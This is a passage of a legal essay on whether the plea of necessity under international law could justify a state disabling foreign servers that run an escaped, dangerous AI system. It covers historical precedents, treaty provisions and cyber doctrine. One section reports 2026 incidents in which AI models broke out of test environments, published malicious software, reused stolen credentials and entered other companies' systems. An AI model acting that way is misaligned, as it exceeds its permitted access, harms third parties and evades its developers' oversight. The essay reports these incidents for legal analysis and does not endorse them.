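# The plea of necessity as a legal basis for disabling foreign servers that host a dangerous AI system

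## What the plea of necessity is and when an AI emergency would raise it

A state that has broken an obligation under international law can plead necessity, arguing that it should not bear responsibility because the breach was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The modern wording is in Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts that drafts and restates international law. It is an open question whether the plea could cover a state that uses the internet to disable servers in another country because they are running a dangerous AI system, and no court has decided such a case.

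In a hypothetical case, an AI system is running without its developer's permission on 400 rented servers at a commercial data centre. The centre has 10,000 servers in total and also hosts the patient records of 20 hospitals and a payment system with three million users. The country where the centre is located is the host state. In about 12 hours, the AI system will cut off the electricity of another country, the acting state. The acting state has asked the host state for a shutdown, but the host state has answered that a shutdown order takes three days, which is about 60 hours too late. The developer state, where a company built the system, could be a third country or the acting state.

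The acting state has three options. It can filter traffic at its own border, hoping to keep the system away from its grid. It can remotely shut down the 400 servers. Or it can remotely cut power to the whole site, which would stop the AI system but also shut down the other 9,600 servers.

### What happened in 2026

Parts of this example have already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In response, Anthropic searched its own test records and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Testers had told Anthropic's Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration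 had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the security company's infrastructure.

Anthropic at first attributed these events mainly to operational failure. In September it added a fourth incident and judged the models more harshly, finding them reckless and biased towards reading real surroundings as simulated. Other developers had similar cases. Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed one of its models exploited a security vulnerability at another company. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had confirmed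 its Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May. In one case the model guessed passwords, and in the other two it found working credentials in a public repository.

None of these incidents amounts to the worked example. They arose in tests, and the developer could still end the run. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in its four cases, and it reported that no model had copied itself elsewhere in the first three. OpenAI's case looks worse on coordination. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, reported that the models had used an internal message board to help one another before the breach. Still, Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, counts breaking into systems and breaking out of test environments as having happened, and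 full escape as hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". The example assumes both a full escape and the ability to black out a country. The 2026 incidents are evidence for a narrower premise, that a model can enter strangers' computers without any person having meant it to.

### Why the acting state would need the plea

Under Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution would be fairly easy to establish here, because a government's cyber agency is an organ of the state, and the conduct of a private security firm acting on the government's instructions is also attributable to the state. A breach is harder to establish. The obvious candidate for the obligation breached by remote disabling is the duty to respect the host state's sovereignty, meaning its authority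 over its territory and what is located there.

Governments disagree about what that duty forbids in cyberspace. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, sorts them into three groups. France and the African Union, whose common position represents 55 states, treat any unauthorised access to computer infrastructure in another country as a violation, whatever its effects. Most Western states accept sovereignty as a binding rule but find a violation only where there is physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with inherently governmental functions. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 restatement of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes the same view. The United Kingdom does not accept that such a rule has yet formed, and the United States has avoided committing itself. Kurosaki thinks the law is moving towards the French and African position, but notes that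 customary law depends on consistent state practice that states regard as legally required, not on a count of governments.

Applying these views to the example requires inference, but the results differ considerably. Filtering traffic at the border happens on the acting state's own territory, so it should not violate the host's sovereignty under any of them, though it might still breach a trade or communications treaty. Under France's view, shutting down the 400 servers would violate sovereignty from the first unauthorised login. It probably would for the states that look to effects too, since the servers stop working, although a government could argue that a shutdown is too slight to count if the operator can undo it with a restart. Japan, which belongs to this group, already authorises "remote access and neutralization measures" under its cyberdefence framework, and Kurosaki notes that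 it relies on the leeway the effects test allows.

On the British view, there may be no breach. Britain relies instead on the ban on intervention in another state's affairs, which concerns coercion, and switching off an AI system that nobody authorised does not obviously force the host government to change any policy. If the shutdown breaks no obligation, the acting state does not need to plead necessity. But the host state or a court may not share this view of sovereignty, so a careful legal adviser would argue first that the shutdown broke no rule and then plead necessity in case that argument fails.

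### Primary rules, secondary rules and the six grounds

Necessity is a secondary rule of international law. Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) explain in *The Plea of Necessity* that primary rules impose obligations and prohibitions, such as the duty to respect sovereignty. Secondary rules apply once an obligation has been identified, and determine when conduct counts as a state's own, what consequences follow from a breach, and on what grounds an act that departs from an obligation is nevertheless not wrongful. These grounds are called "circumstances precluding wrongfulness", and the Articles contain six: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity.

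The division between primary and secondary rules is not tidy. Self-defence and countermeasures preclude wrongfulness, but states also have a right to resort to them, which makes them look like primary rules. Arimatsu and Schmitt record that legal experts disagree about whether necessity also gives a state a right or only relieves it of responsibility temporarily.

Two of the six grounds, force majeure and distress, do not fit the example. Force majeure concerns an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to perform the obligation, and the acting state can leave the foreign servers alone. Distress protects a person who has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the lives of people entrusted to their care, such as the captain of a sinking ship who shelters in foreign waters. A government could argue that it has 12 hours to save patients on ventilators,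 but stretching "entrusted" to include a whole population would leave very little for necessity to cover.

### What Article 25 requires

Article 25 bars a state from invoking necessity unless it meets all the conditions listed there.

1. An essential interest must be at stake. The Article contains no list of such interests. In the example the acting state would point to its electricity supply and to everything that depends on it.
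2. The peril to that interest must be "grave and imminent". The acting state has to show how bad the power cut would be and why it should believe the forecast of 12 hours.
3. The act must be "the only way" to safeguard the interest. If filtering at the border would protect the grid, neither of the remote options passes.
4. The act must not "seriously impair" an essential interest of the state or states to which the acting state owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole. The 20 hospitals make this a serious obstacle to cutting power to the entire site, and much less of one to shutting down 400 servers.
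5. The obligation must not itself exclude the plea. States can agree on a rule that they mean to apply in emergencies too, and a state that has accepted such a rule cannot then cite an emergency against it.
6. The acting state must not have "contributed to the situation of necessity". This is where it matters who built the AI system, and who failed to contain it.

A state cannot plead necessity if the obligation it breached excludes the plea or if the state helped to cause the danger. These conditions apply "in any case", no matter how grave the peril or how careful the response.

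Two further provisions limit what a successful plea achieves. Under Article 26, no circumstance precluding wrongfulness can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on aggression from which the law allows no departure. Under Article 27, the state must comply with its obligation again to the extent that the circumstance no longer exists, and the plea does not settle whether the state owes compensation for material loss. So once the AI system is off the 400 servers and the danger has passed, the acting state could not cite necessity for keeping its access to them, and it might still owe compensation for the data centre's losses.

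The UN General Assembly annexed the Articles to a resolution in December 2001. They are not a treaty, so their force comes from the customary law they restate. Arimatsu and Schmitt consider them a generally reliable restatement. The Tallinn Manual experts adapted the plea to cyber operations in their Rule 26. Kurosaki, writing about attacks on AI infrastructure, calls the plea "narrow and contested".

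### How necessity differs from the other grounds

A state facing a hostile cyber operation usually starts with retorsion, which means unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats or imposing sanctions. These acts put pressure on governments and people, and it is hard to see what they could do about an AI system with 12 hours to run. The grounds that could support direct action against the servers compare as follows.

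| Ground | What triggers it | Must the host state be at fault? | Is force allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | The host state's valid agreement | No | Only within the limits of the agreement |
| Self-defence | An armed attack | Disputed where the attacker is not a state | Yes |
| Countermeasures | An earlier unlawful act by the host state | Yes | No |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | No | Disputed, and never in breach of a peremptory norm |

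Consent would be by far the best outcome for the acting state. If the host state cannot issue its own order in time, it might still permit the acting state to shut the servers down remotely. That permission would cover only what its terms allow, so consent to disabling 400 servers would not cover cutting power to the site. In the example, the host state has said only how long its own procedure takes, which does not amount to consent.

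Self-defence requires an armed attack, and Arimatsu and Schmitt show how unsettled that term is for cyber operations. The International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, held in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment that only the gravest uses of force qualify, whereas the United States regards every use of force as an armed attack. When Arimatsu and Schmitt wrote, only France had openly said that an operation which destroys nothing and injures nobody could justify a forcible response, and no state had yet relied on self-defence against a cyber operation. A national blackout might well kill people, which would strengthen the claim, but the claim also depends on who is attacking. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many governments accepted that a state may defend itself against a group like al-Qaeda that acts without meaningful state involvement, though the Court showed discomfort with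 that idea in 2004 and 2005. The United States and some others go further and would act on the territory of a host state that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with the attackers itself. A host state that needs three days when only 12 hours are available looks unable. But al-Qaeda was an organisation of people with a purpose, and extending the law of armed attack to software that acts for nobody would be a further step.

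A state may take countermeasures only against another state that has acted unlawfully, and only to induce that state to meet its obligations. They must be proportionate to the injury and may not involve force. Under the Articles, a state that must act urgently to preserve its rights can skip the usual notice and offer of negotiations, but it still needs an unlawful act to respond to. There is none here unless the host state's three-day delay breaches one of its own duties. Countermeasures also do not fit the acting state's purpose, which is to stop the AI system whether or not the host state is meeting its obligations.

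Necessity avoids both problems because its conditions concern the danger and the response. Who caused the danger matters only if the acting state contributed to it. For this reason, Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that necessity is often a more defensible legal basis than the alternatives for responding to serious hostile operations. They had in mind hackers and the governments that hide behind them, where the victim often cannot prove in time who was responsible. If an AI system is running on its own account, there may be no responsible state, so their argument seems even stronger. But because the plea does not depend on fault, the host state and its hospitals could suffer for an emergency in which they had no part.

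## How abuse of necessity led to a narrow rule

Article 25 has so many conditions because earlier versions of the plea had very few, and governments used them to excuse serious wrongs. Early writers treated necessity as part of a state's natural right to preserve itself. Sloane (2012), in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity*, traces this idea through Alberico Gentili, Hugo Grotius and Emer de Vattel, who wrote on the law of nations between the late sixteenth and the mid-eighteenth century. They reasoned that a state does not have to obey a rule if doing so would end its existence.

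Vattel gave the example of a nation with no provisions, which may make its neighbours sell it food at a fair price and may take the food by force if they refuse. It may also seize foreigners' ships, wagons and horses, though it ought to pay for them if it can. Grotius also required anyone pleading necessity to try every other way first, to take nothing from an owner in equal need, and to make restitution where possible. He even let a state fighting a just war occupy a place on neutral soil if the enemy was certain to seize it and do irreparable harm from there, provided that the state took no more than its security required and gave the place back afterwards.

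Nineteenth-century lawyers counted self-preservation among the "fundamental rights" of states, and the American jurist Henry Wheaton thought all the others rested on it. In 1829 Herbert Jenner, a legal adviser to the British Crown, called self-preservation "the first and paramount duty of every Nation" and concluded that the law would permit any measure necessary to it, even one that infringed other states' rights to some degree. Jenner was advising on Mexico's detention of a British ship, so he was conceding the point against his own government.

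### The invasion of Belgium and Luxembourg

In August 1914 Germany planned to defeat France quickly by marching around the French border defences, through Luxembourg and Belgium. Both countries were neutral under treaties that Prussia had signed. German troops entered Luxembourg on 2 August, and that evening Germany demanded free passage through Belgium and gave it twelve hours to answer. A British note of 4 August, reprinted in *Weltkrieg und Zusammenbruch* (1931), records that Belgium refused the demand as a flagrant violation of the law of nations. Britain, also a party to the treaty on Belgian neutrality, protested. German troops crossed the Belgian border on 4 August.

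The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann-Hollweg, then addressed parliament. "We are now in a state of necessity, and necessity knows no law", he said, in the translation that The Spectator (1914) printed. He admitted that the invasion was "contrary to the dictates of international law". France had promised to respect Belgian neutrality for as long as Germany did, but he said Germany knew that France stood ready to invade: "France could wait, but we could not wait." He promised that Germany would make good the wrong once it had reached its military goal. After the Belgian city of Liège fell, Germany asked again for free passage. *Germany's Renewed Request for Free Passage through Belgium* records Germany's regret at the "necessity" of invading and Belgium's second refusal.

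The Spectator translated the German word *Notwehr* as "state of necessity", but it normally means self-defence. Self-defence fits badly here because Belgium was not threatening Germany. The supposed danger came from France and the harm fell on Belgium, which makes the claim one of necessity.

The plea in the speech is also uncomfortably close to what Grotius would have allowed. Bethmann-Hollweg claimed that France was about to use neutral ground, that Germany had no time for anything else, and that it would repair the damage. The plea was weak on the facts, because nobody outside the German government could test the claim about France before the troops moved, and much of the hurry came from Germany's own war plan.

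### Ago's draft and the doubts about it

The UN Charter of 1945 banned the use of force between states, which removed the most dangerous use of the plea. The International Law Commission still had to decide whether any of the plea should remain. Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who had drafted this part of the Articles, thought some of it should. In his 1980 report, he insisted that self-preservation and necessity were "in no way identical" and proposed a new rule as draft Article 33.

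By then Ago was a judge at the International Court of Justice, but he returned in June 1980 to defend the draft. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 1618th meeting* (1980) shows what he was trading. Since the plea could not justify armed force, he argued, there was no point in confining it to threats to a state's existence. An essential interest was enough. The old plea had a very high threshold and hardly any limit on what a state could do once it had crossed it. Ago lowered the threshold and put the limits on the response. (He was less strict about minor uses of force, because he wanted a state to be able to cross a border to deal with a fire that endangered its own territory.)

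Several members were uneasy about the plea. The chairman, Christopher Pinto, suspected that necessity was more a state of mind than a condition of things. He also doubted that anyone could compare two states' interests without a scale of values that all states accept. Nikolai Ushakov suggested treating necessity only as an extenuating circumstance. He described how a dispute might escalate if one state acted out of necessity, the victim replied with countermeasures, and the first state reacted to those. Senjin Tsuruoka wanted a third party to judge whether a state had misused the plea.

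Ago replied that disputes about who should decide could arise under any of the draft articles, so he saw no reason to settle the matter in the one on necessity. He also thought that leaving necessity out would be more dangerous than including it. Every legal system recognises the idea, so states would go on invoking it without the Commission's limits. This is probably the best argument for having Article 25. But the Commission never added Tsuruoka's third party, and the Article still has no procedure for checking a state's claim before the state acts.

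The Commission tightened Ago's wording that summer, so that a state cannot plead necessity if it has "contributed" to the emergency, rather than only if it had "caused" it. It did so even though Ago had asked whether it was fair to deny any excuse to a country in extreme danger because its financial policy had been too lax.

Doubts about the plea continued for years. In 1990 an arbitral tribunal heard a dispute between New Zealand and France over France's early removal of two of its agents from confinement on a Pacific island. The agents had been involved in sinking the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior*. The tribunal remarked on the "controversial character" of draft Article 33. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, a critical essay on the Tallinn Manual, considers this remark significant because the Commission later cited the same case as an authority for Article 25. In governments'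 *Comments and observations* (1998) on the full draft, the United Kingdom warned that the plea was open to very serious abuse. Mongolia, as Sloane notes, stressed how hard it is to balance one state's interests against international obligations.

James Crawford, the Australian lawyer who guided the Articles through their final revision, recognized the problem. He once placed necessity at the "outer edge of the tolerance of international law" for wrongful conduct. But he still kept the plea, and most of the 1980 draft remained in the 2001 text.

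### From draft Article 33 to Article 25

The matches in the last column are inferences from the 1914 case and the 1980 debate, because the Commission did not match each line to a particular abuse.

| Subject | Draft Article 33, as adopted in 1980 | Article 25, 2001 | Abuse it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | A state may not invoke necessity unless it meets the conditions | Same | Claiming necessity as a right |
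| Interest | An essential interest "of the State" | "An essential interest" | Acting for mere advantage |
| Peril | Grave and imminent | Same | Acting on a guess about a rival's plans |
| Alternatives | "Only means" | "Only way" | Choosing the quickest or cheapest course |
| Harm to others | No serious harm to an essential interest of the state owed the obligation | Also protects other states owed it and the international community as a whole | Making a weaker neighbour bear the loss |
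| Exclusion | A treaty excludes the plea, explicitly or implicitly | The obligation excludes the plea, whatever its source | Dropping a promise when it starts to matter |
| Contribution | The state contributed to the emergency | Same | Creating the emergency |
| Peremptory norms | An exception within the draft article | Moved to Article 26, which covers all six grounds | Invading another country |

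Ago first proposed a positive rule, under which necessity precluded wrongfulness if certain conditions held. Sir Francis Vallat, the British member, suggested starting from a prohibition instead, and Pinto supported him. The model was Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state escape a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only as an exception. Ago agreed that negative wording might give the rule more force.

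In practice, the negative wording puts the burden of proof on the acting state. In the worked example, that state would lose if it could not support its 12-hour forecast with evidence. The Tallinn Manual returns to positive wording in Rule 26, which begins "A State may act", but its commentary keeps the conditions that the rule leaves out.

The 2001 changes mostly protect other states, but the shorter phrase "an essential interest" helps the acting state, because the interest no longer has to be its own. A government could therefore argue that it disabled the servers to protect several countries' power grids, or an interest of the international community.

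### How much support Article 25 has in custom

Sloane accepts that customary law contained a plea of necessity but objects that Article 25 describes a different one. In 1997 the International Court of Justice declared in its Danube dam judgment that custom recognised the plea, citing only the Commission's draft as authority. Four years later the Commission relied on that statement to support Article 25. In 2004 the Court treated the Article as custom, again without examining what states had done.

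The Commission listed older cases, but Sloane finds most of them weak. The security incidents all concerned a state's survival, as did the Russian Indemnity award of 1912. In that case, the Ottoman Empire argued that insurrections and wars had left it unable to pay its debts to Russia on time. The tribunal accepted that its finances were in serious trouble but rejected the defence because paying about six million francs would not have endangered the empire's existence. In several environmental cases, an official had called a measure "necessary" without making a legal plea. Sloane found no international tribunal before the twenty-first century that had upheld necessity on the merits.

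The best evidence for a lower threshold comes from a 1939 case about Greek debts to a Belgian railway company. Belgium's lawyer agreed in principle that a state need not pay a debt if paying would jeopardise its essential public services. Ago concluded that the court had implicitly accepted this. Sloane calls the passage cherry-picked, because Greece had argued in the same case that its existence was at stake. He seems right about the court, which never ruled on the point. Still, Belgium's concession went against its own interest and is useful to a state worried about its electricity supply.

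The usual reply to Sloane is that the law now matches the text. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea relied on draft Article 33 in 1999, and arbitrators in the disputes over Argentina's financial crisis routinely applied Article 25. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* shows that most of these decisions add little, because the tribunals largely assumed what they needed to prove. Government statements are stronger evidence of custom. Germany and the Netherlands, among others, have said that states can plead necessity in response to cyber operations. The essay concludes that custom supports the plea itself, along with the requirements of an essential interest, a grave and imminent peril and a sole means of protection. It finds that custom's support is less certain for the condition protecting other states' essential interests, which the host state would most want to rely on.

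Sloane's argument would weaken both sides' cases in the worked example. If custom still contained only the classical plea, the acting state would probably fail, because a blackout can kill people without ending a state's existence. But if the state's survival were at stake, the 20 hospitals at the data centre might not count against it at all.

### What could recur when a strong cyber power acts

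The risk that carries over most directly from 1914 is that the acting state judges its own case. It would decide within hours, probably on secret intelligence about what the AI system was going to do. The host state could not check this intelligence in time, as Belgium could not check what Germany claimed to know about France. Under the Danube dam judgment, a state is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions, but a court would reach that question years after the shutdown, if it ever had jurisdiction. Sloane points out that national legal systems can allow a necessity defence because they have legislatures, compulsory courts and police to control it. International law has no reliable equivalent of these institutions.

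Unequal power would matter too, because few governments can find and remotely shut down 400 particular servers in a foreign data centre, and those that can would be much more hesitant to do it to one another than to a small country. Article 25 applies equally to all states, but mostly strong states are able to use it this way. A fair test of such a plea would be whether the acting state would accept the same operation against its own data centres on the same evidence.

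The example differs from 1914 in several ways. Shutting down 400 servers is not an occupation, and the operator may be able to restart them. Germany chose the twelve-hour deadline it gave Belgium, whereas the deadline in the example depends on how fast the AI system progresses. The host state has also admitted that its procedure would take too long. If all of this is true, the acting state has a far better case than Bethmann-Hollweg had. Its promise to pay for the damage would add little, because Bethmann-Hollweg also promised to pay.

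Secrecy could make abuse harder to detect than it was in 1914. Bethmann-Hollweg defended the invasion openly in parliament, and other governments could answer him. A state that disables foreign servers may never admit it. It would then never have to plead necessity, and nobody could hold it to the conditions of Article 25.

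## Past cases in which states destroyed or seized foreign property

Governments have seldom pleaded necessity by name, even when they acted openly. The International Law Commission cited a handful of incidents in support of Article 25, five of which involved destroying or seizing foreign property to avert a danger. These five are the nearest precedents for disabling servers abroad. Portugal acted against property on its own territory in 1832 and Britain against property on American territory in 1837, while the other three incidents took place at sea, outside any state's territory.

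### Two cases from the 1830s

In 1832, Portugal took property from British subjects living there to supply troops fighting an insurgency, although it had promised Britain by treaty to respect that property. The British consul general in Lisbon reported that the Viscount de Santarem claimed a right to do so "under the plea of necessity". Sloane recounts that the Crown consulted Herbert Jenner, who had advised on the British ship held in Mexico three years earlier. Jenner relied on Vattel and thought the treaty should not deprive Portugal of means that were "absolutely and indispensably necessary" to its safety or its existence.

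This is the only one of the five cases in which a government expressly pleaded necessity, and the injured state's adviser accepted the plea in principle. But the property was inside Portugal. The Portuguese government broke a promise about how it would treat foreigners at home, without entering another state's territory. An acting state could cite the case to show that an emergency may override foreigners' property rights, but not to show that it may override them across a border.

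In 1837, British troops crossed the border into New York and boarded the *Caroline*, an American vessel that local sympathisers were using to help rebels in Canada. The troops set the ship on fire and let it drift to its destruction at Niagara Falls. The raid killed and injured Americans. Britain defended it by the "necessity of self-defence and self-preservation". Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied that only "a clear and absolute necessity" could justify such an act, and the American minister in London doubted that the ship had threatened Britain's existence.

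In 1842 the two governments agreed on the principle and closed the dispute without settling the facts. Lord Ashburton, Britain's special envoy, wrote that "a strong overpowering necessity" could suspend the duty to respect another state's territory, though only for the shortest possible time and within the narrowest limits. The Americans accepted this standard without conceding that the raid had met it. Sloane mentions no payment to the owners in either dispute.

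Of the five cases, the *Caroline* is the closest on its facts to the worked example. Private people were using private property to cause harm across a border, and the government of the territory was not itself attacking anyone. But Britain destroyed the ship by armed force, which international law did not generally ban in 1837, and lawyers now cite Webster's letters mostly as a test for self-defence. Sloane thinks they misread Webster, because there was no law on the resort to force for Webster to apply. Sloane treats the case as one of necessity, but only for a state facing war or a comparable threat to its security. A government that shuts down servers without sending troops might still cite Ashburton's principle, provided the shutdown is not itself a use of force.

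### Seals and halibut

By the early 1890s, heavy hunting had reduced the number of fur seals at the breeding grounds off Russia's Pacific coast. In 1892 the Russian cruiser *Zabraka* seized three British sealing vessels more than 40 miles from the Commander Islands, outside Russian waters, although no treaty barred the British from hunting there. The following year Russia banned sealing within 10 nautical miles of its coast and within 30 miles of the islands.

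In February 1893 the Russian foreign minister wrote to the British ambassador that the hunting season was about to open and spoke of the "absolute necessity of immediate precautionary measures". He suggested that the measures might count as force majeure, "assimilated to cases of self-defence", and offered to negotiate a lasting arrangement. Sloane doubts that any of the three grounds in the letter (necessity, force majeure and self-defence) would have worked. He thinks the minister used "necessity" in its ordinary sense rather than as a legal plea.

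It is unclear what the minister was defending. Sloane connects his letter with the seizure of the ships, while a UN Secretariat study published by the International Law Commission (1978) connects it with the ban. The study's reading seems better, since an approaching season is a reason to ban hunting but hardly a reason for arrests made the year before. If so, the minister was arguing for closing part of the sea to hunters, which lends little support to taking their property. Britain eventually accepted the restricted zones, but only for the future, and according to Sloane this ruled out any claim for reparations.

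In a similar dispute a century later, in 1995, Canada arrested the Spanish fishing vessel *Estai* about 245 miles from the Canadian coast, beyond the zone in which Canada had the right to control fishing. Canada argued that it had to stop Spanish crews from overfishing Greenland halibut, and it had already passed a law declaring that urgent action was necessary to save the stocks. Spain considered the arrest an illegal use of force and a breach of the law of the sea, and the European Community also protested. Within weeks Canada agreed to release the ship and to stop applying its new rules to Spanish and Portuguese vessels, but both sides kept their legal positions.

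Spain also sued at the International Court of Justice. Canada had excluded disputes of this kind when it accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so in 1998 the Court declined to hear the case. Spain got its ship back but did not receive damages or a ruling on the arrest.

Canada never pleaded necessity. It denied that it had broken any rule, and as Sloane observes, offering a defence would have looked like admitting a breach. The case therefore only weakly supports the plea, but it is a useful guide to how governments behave. A state that disabled foreign servers would have the same reason to deny any breach and not mention Article 25, particularly if it shares the British view of sovereignty in cyberspace.

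### The Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground on the Seven Stones reef, between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End. *International Maritime Conventions Volume III* puts its cargo at 119,328 tons of crude oil, bound for Milford Haven in Wales. The reef was outside British territorial waters, but the oil threatened the coast of Cornwall. After several attempts to contain the spill failed, the British government bombed the ship to burn the oil still on board.

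Neither the owner nor any government protested, according to *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, and Britain offered no legal justification. It stressed that the danger was extreme and that it had bombed the ship only after everything else had failed. Those two points correspond closely to the "grave and imminent peril" and "only way" requirements of Article 25, but Britain was describing events, not pleading necessity.

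This is still the strongest of the five precedents. It happened after the UN Charter, the destruction was deliberate, the property was foreign and private, and no state objected. The silence is hard to interpret, though. Other governments may have thought the bombing lawful, seen no point in defending a wreck that was polluting the sea, or wanted to keep the same option for their own coasts. Sloane allows that the lack of protest could count as evidence of custom, but he thinks the treaty on such accidents that states quickly negotiated afterward points the other way. He infers from it that they preferred agreed rules to the judgment of whichever state the oil was threatening.

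### The 1969 convention on oil pollution emergencies

Governments adopted the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* in Brussels in November 1969. According to a summary by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, the convention entered into force in May 1975, and a 1973 protocol extended it to dangerous substances other than oil.

Under Article I, a coastal state that has joined the convention may take measures on the high seas against a "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution to its coastline or related interests, which include fishing, tourism and public health. The danger must follow from a shipping accident or related acts, and it must be reasonable to expect major harm. The state may not act against warships or other government ships on non-commercial service.

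Before it acts, the coastal state must consult the other affected states, above all the flag state (the country whose flag the ship flies). It must notify the people and companies it knows have interests at stake and take their views into account. It may consult independent experts from a list kept by the shipping agency. In "cases of extreme urgency" the state can skip these steps or break them off. Even then, it must do its best to avoid any risk to human life, and it must promptly tell the states and owners concerned, and the head of the agency, what it has done.

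The measures must be proportionate to the actual or threatened damage. Article V requires the parties to consider how extensive and probable the damage would be without action, how likely the action is to work, and how much damage it could do. The measures must stop once they have achieved their purpose.

A state that does more than was reasonably necessary owes compensation only for the excess. If negotiation fails, any state concerned can insist on conciliation and then on arbitration. The state that acted cannot refuse either one merely because the claimant has not yet sought a remedy in the acting state's courts.

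The convention gives coastal states a right to act, so a state that complies with it does not need an excuse. It is in some ways more permissive than Article 25, because "reasonably necessary" is an easier test to pass than "the only way" and no clause excludes a state that contributed to the accident. In return, the coastal state accepts that an arbitrator may review its decision afterwards, which is roughly the outside check that Tsuruoka wanted and Article 25 lacks.

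Sloane's inference about the treaty therefore seems only partly right. States did want rules and a way to settle disputes, but the exception for extreme urgency leaves the first decision to the coastal state, and Article VII preserves any rights that states already had. The negotiators may have believed that a right to intervene existed before 1969 and that states needed a procedure for using it.

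### Schaller's proposal for cyber emergencies

Christian Schaller's *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* calls for states to develop a similar procedure for cyber incidents serious enough to raise a plea of necessity. Schaller worries that governments will use the plea as a pretext for interfering with foreign networks and that incidents will then escalate. He would place duties of care on the state that invokes necessity, whereas much of the existing work concerns a state's duty to prevent attacks from its own territory.

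Schaller takes the 1969 convention as a starting point and suggests rules on consultation, information exchange, practical cooperation, points of contact and dispute settlement. He thinks such procedural rules are usually less controversial than rules about what states may do. Because a binding treaty would still be slow and uncertain, he would begin with a political code of conduct. States could work on it in UN expert groups, in regional organisations or in FIRST, a global forum of computer emergency teams. If they came to regard the code as legally binding, it could become customary law. He believes states share an interest in such rules because any of them might need to act in an emergency or find another state acting on its networks.

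Schaller wrote about malicious cyber operations, not AI systems running without anyone's permission. The table applies the steps of the 1969 convention to the worked example, where the acting state has about 12 hours.

| Step in the 1969 convention | Equivalent in the example | Could it fit into 12 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the flag state | Call the host state's cyber emergency contact | Yes, if someone is on duty who can take decisions |
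| Notify owners and consider their views | Call the data centre's operator, who knows which customers use which servers | Yes for the operator, doubtful for every customer |
| Consult listed experts (optional) | Have outside engineers check the forecast of a blackout | Only if they are on call and may see the evidence |
| Weigh proportionality | Compare shutting down 400 servers with cutting power to the site | Yes |
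| Report the measures | Tell the host state, the operator and an international body what was done | Yes, after the shutdown |
| Conciliation and arbitration | A later ruling on whether the shutdown went too far | No, but it does not need to |

Most of these steps are feasible, but several depend on states preparing well in advance. They would have to keep the list of contacts, choose the experts and agree on how to share evidence that may be secret. Preparation could also help the host state shorten its own three-day procedure. That might do more good than any duty placed on the acting state, since foreign action is unnecessary if the host can switch off the servers itself within 12 hours.

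The weak point is the exception for extreme urgency, which would cover almost any AI emergency measured in hours and let the acting state skip everything the procedure requires before it acts. In the example, that state has already asked the host state for a shutdown and received an answer, so under the 1969 wording it could end the consultation there. A cyber version would need a minimum requirement that applies however little time is left, such as one call in which the acting state identifies the 400 servers to the host state and gives the main evidence for the forecast.

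Giving notice is also riskier than it was with oil, because an AI system that could read the data centre's messages might respond by copying itself elsewhere or attacking the grid sooner. The acting state might therefore have good reason to warn only the host government, over a separate channel and shortly before the shutdown. Such an exception would be easy to abuse, so the state should at least have to explain afterwards why it gave so little notice.

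A voluntary code would also lack the most valuable part of the 1969 oil convention, a state's right to demand arbitration, because the prospect of arbitration discourages false claims of urgency. However, Schaller is probably right that a treaty would take too long. The oil convention took more than five years to enter into force after its adoption, even though it dealt with a type of disaster that everyone had just seen. A code that only obliged states to report such shutdowns would still be better than secrecy.

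### A tanker on the high seas and servers on land

Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon* on the high seas, which belong to no state, so it interfered with a Liberian ship but did not enter Liberia. The servers in the example are on the host state's territory, under the authority of its police, courts and regulators. Disabling them without permission would override a government that is present and able to act, though too slowly. The 1969 convention covers measures on the high seas only, so it would not have allowed Britain to bomb the same tanker in a French harbour.

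The tanker was also a much simpler target. It had already run aground, and burning its oil did not disrupt any hospitals. The data centre is a working business, and most of its servers have nothing to do with the danger. The evidence behind a forecast of a blackout is also not visible to everyone, as the oil was. The acting state does have one advantage over Britain in 1967, because a shutdown may be reversible and bombing a ship is not.

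A state seeking a precedent for acting inside another state's territory would have to rely on the *Caroline*. It could quote Ashburton's principle, but the raid was an armed attack on foreign soil, which the UN Charter now generally forbids. In none of the five cases did a state, after 1945, disable property inside another country on grounds of necessity and have that country accept the justification.

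## What governments and the Tallinn Manual say about necessity in cyberspace

The older precedents offer little support for disabling property inside another country. Since 2017, a group of experts and then several governments have published their views on how the plea of necessity works in cyberspace. Norway has gone furthest, saying that a state may sometimes disrupt computers in a country that has done it no wrong.

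### How Rule 26 differs from Article 25

Rule 26 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 lets a state plead necessity when it acts "in response to acts", cyber or otherwise, that put an essential interest in grave and imminent peril, provided that it has no other way to protect that interest. Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility contains the same three conditions but bars the plea unless they are met.

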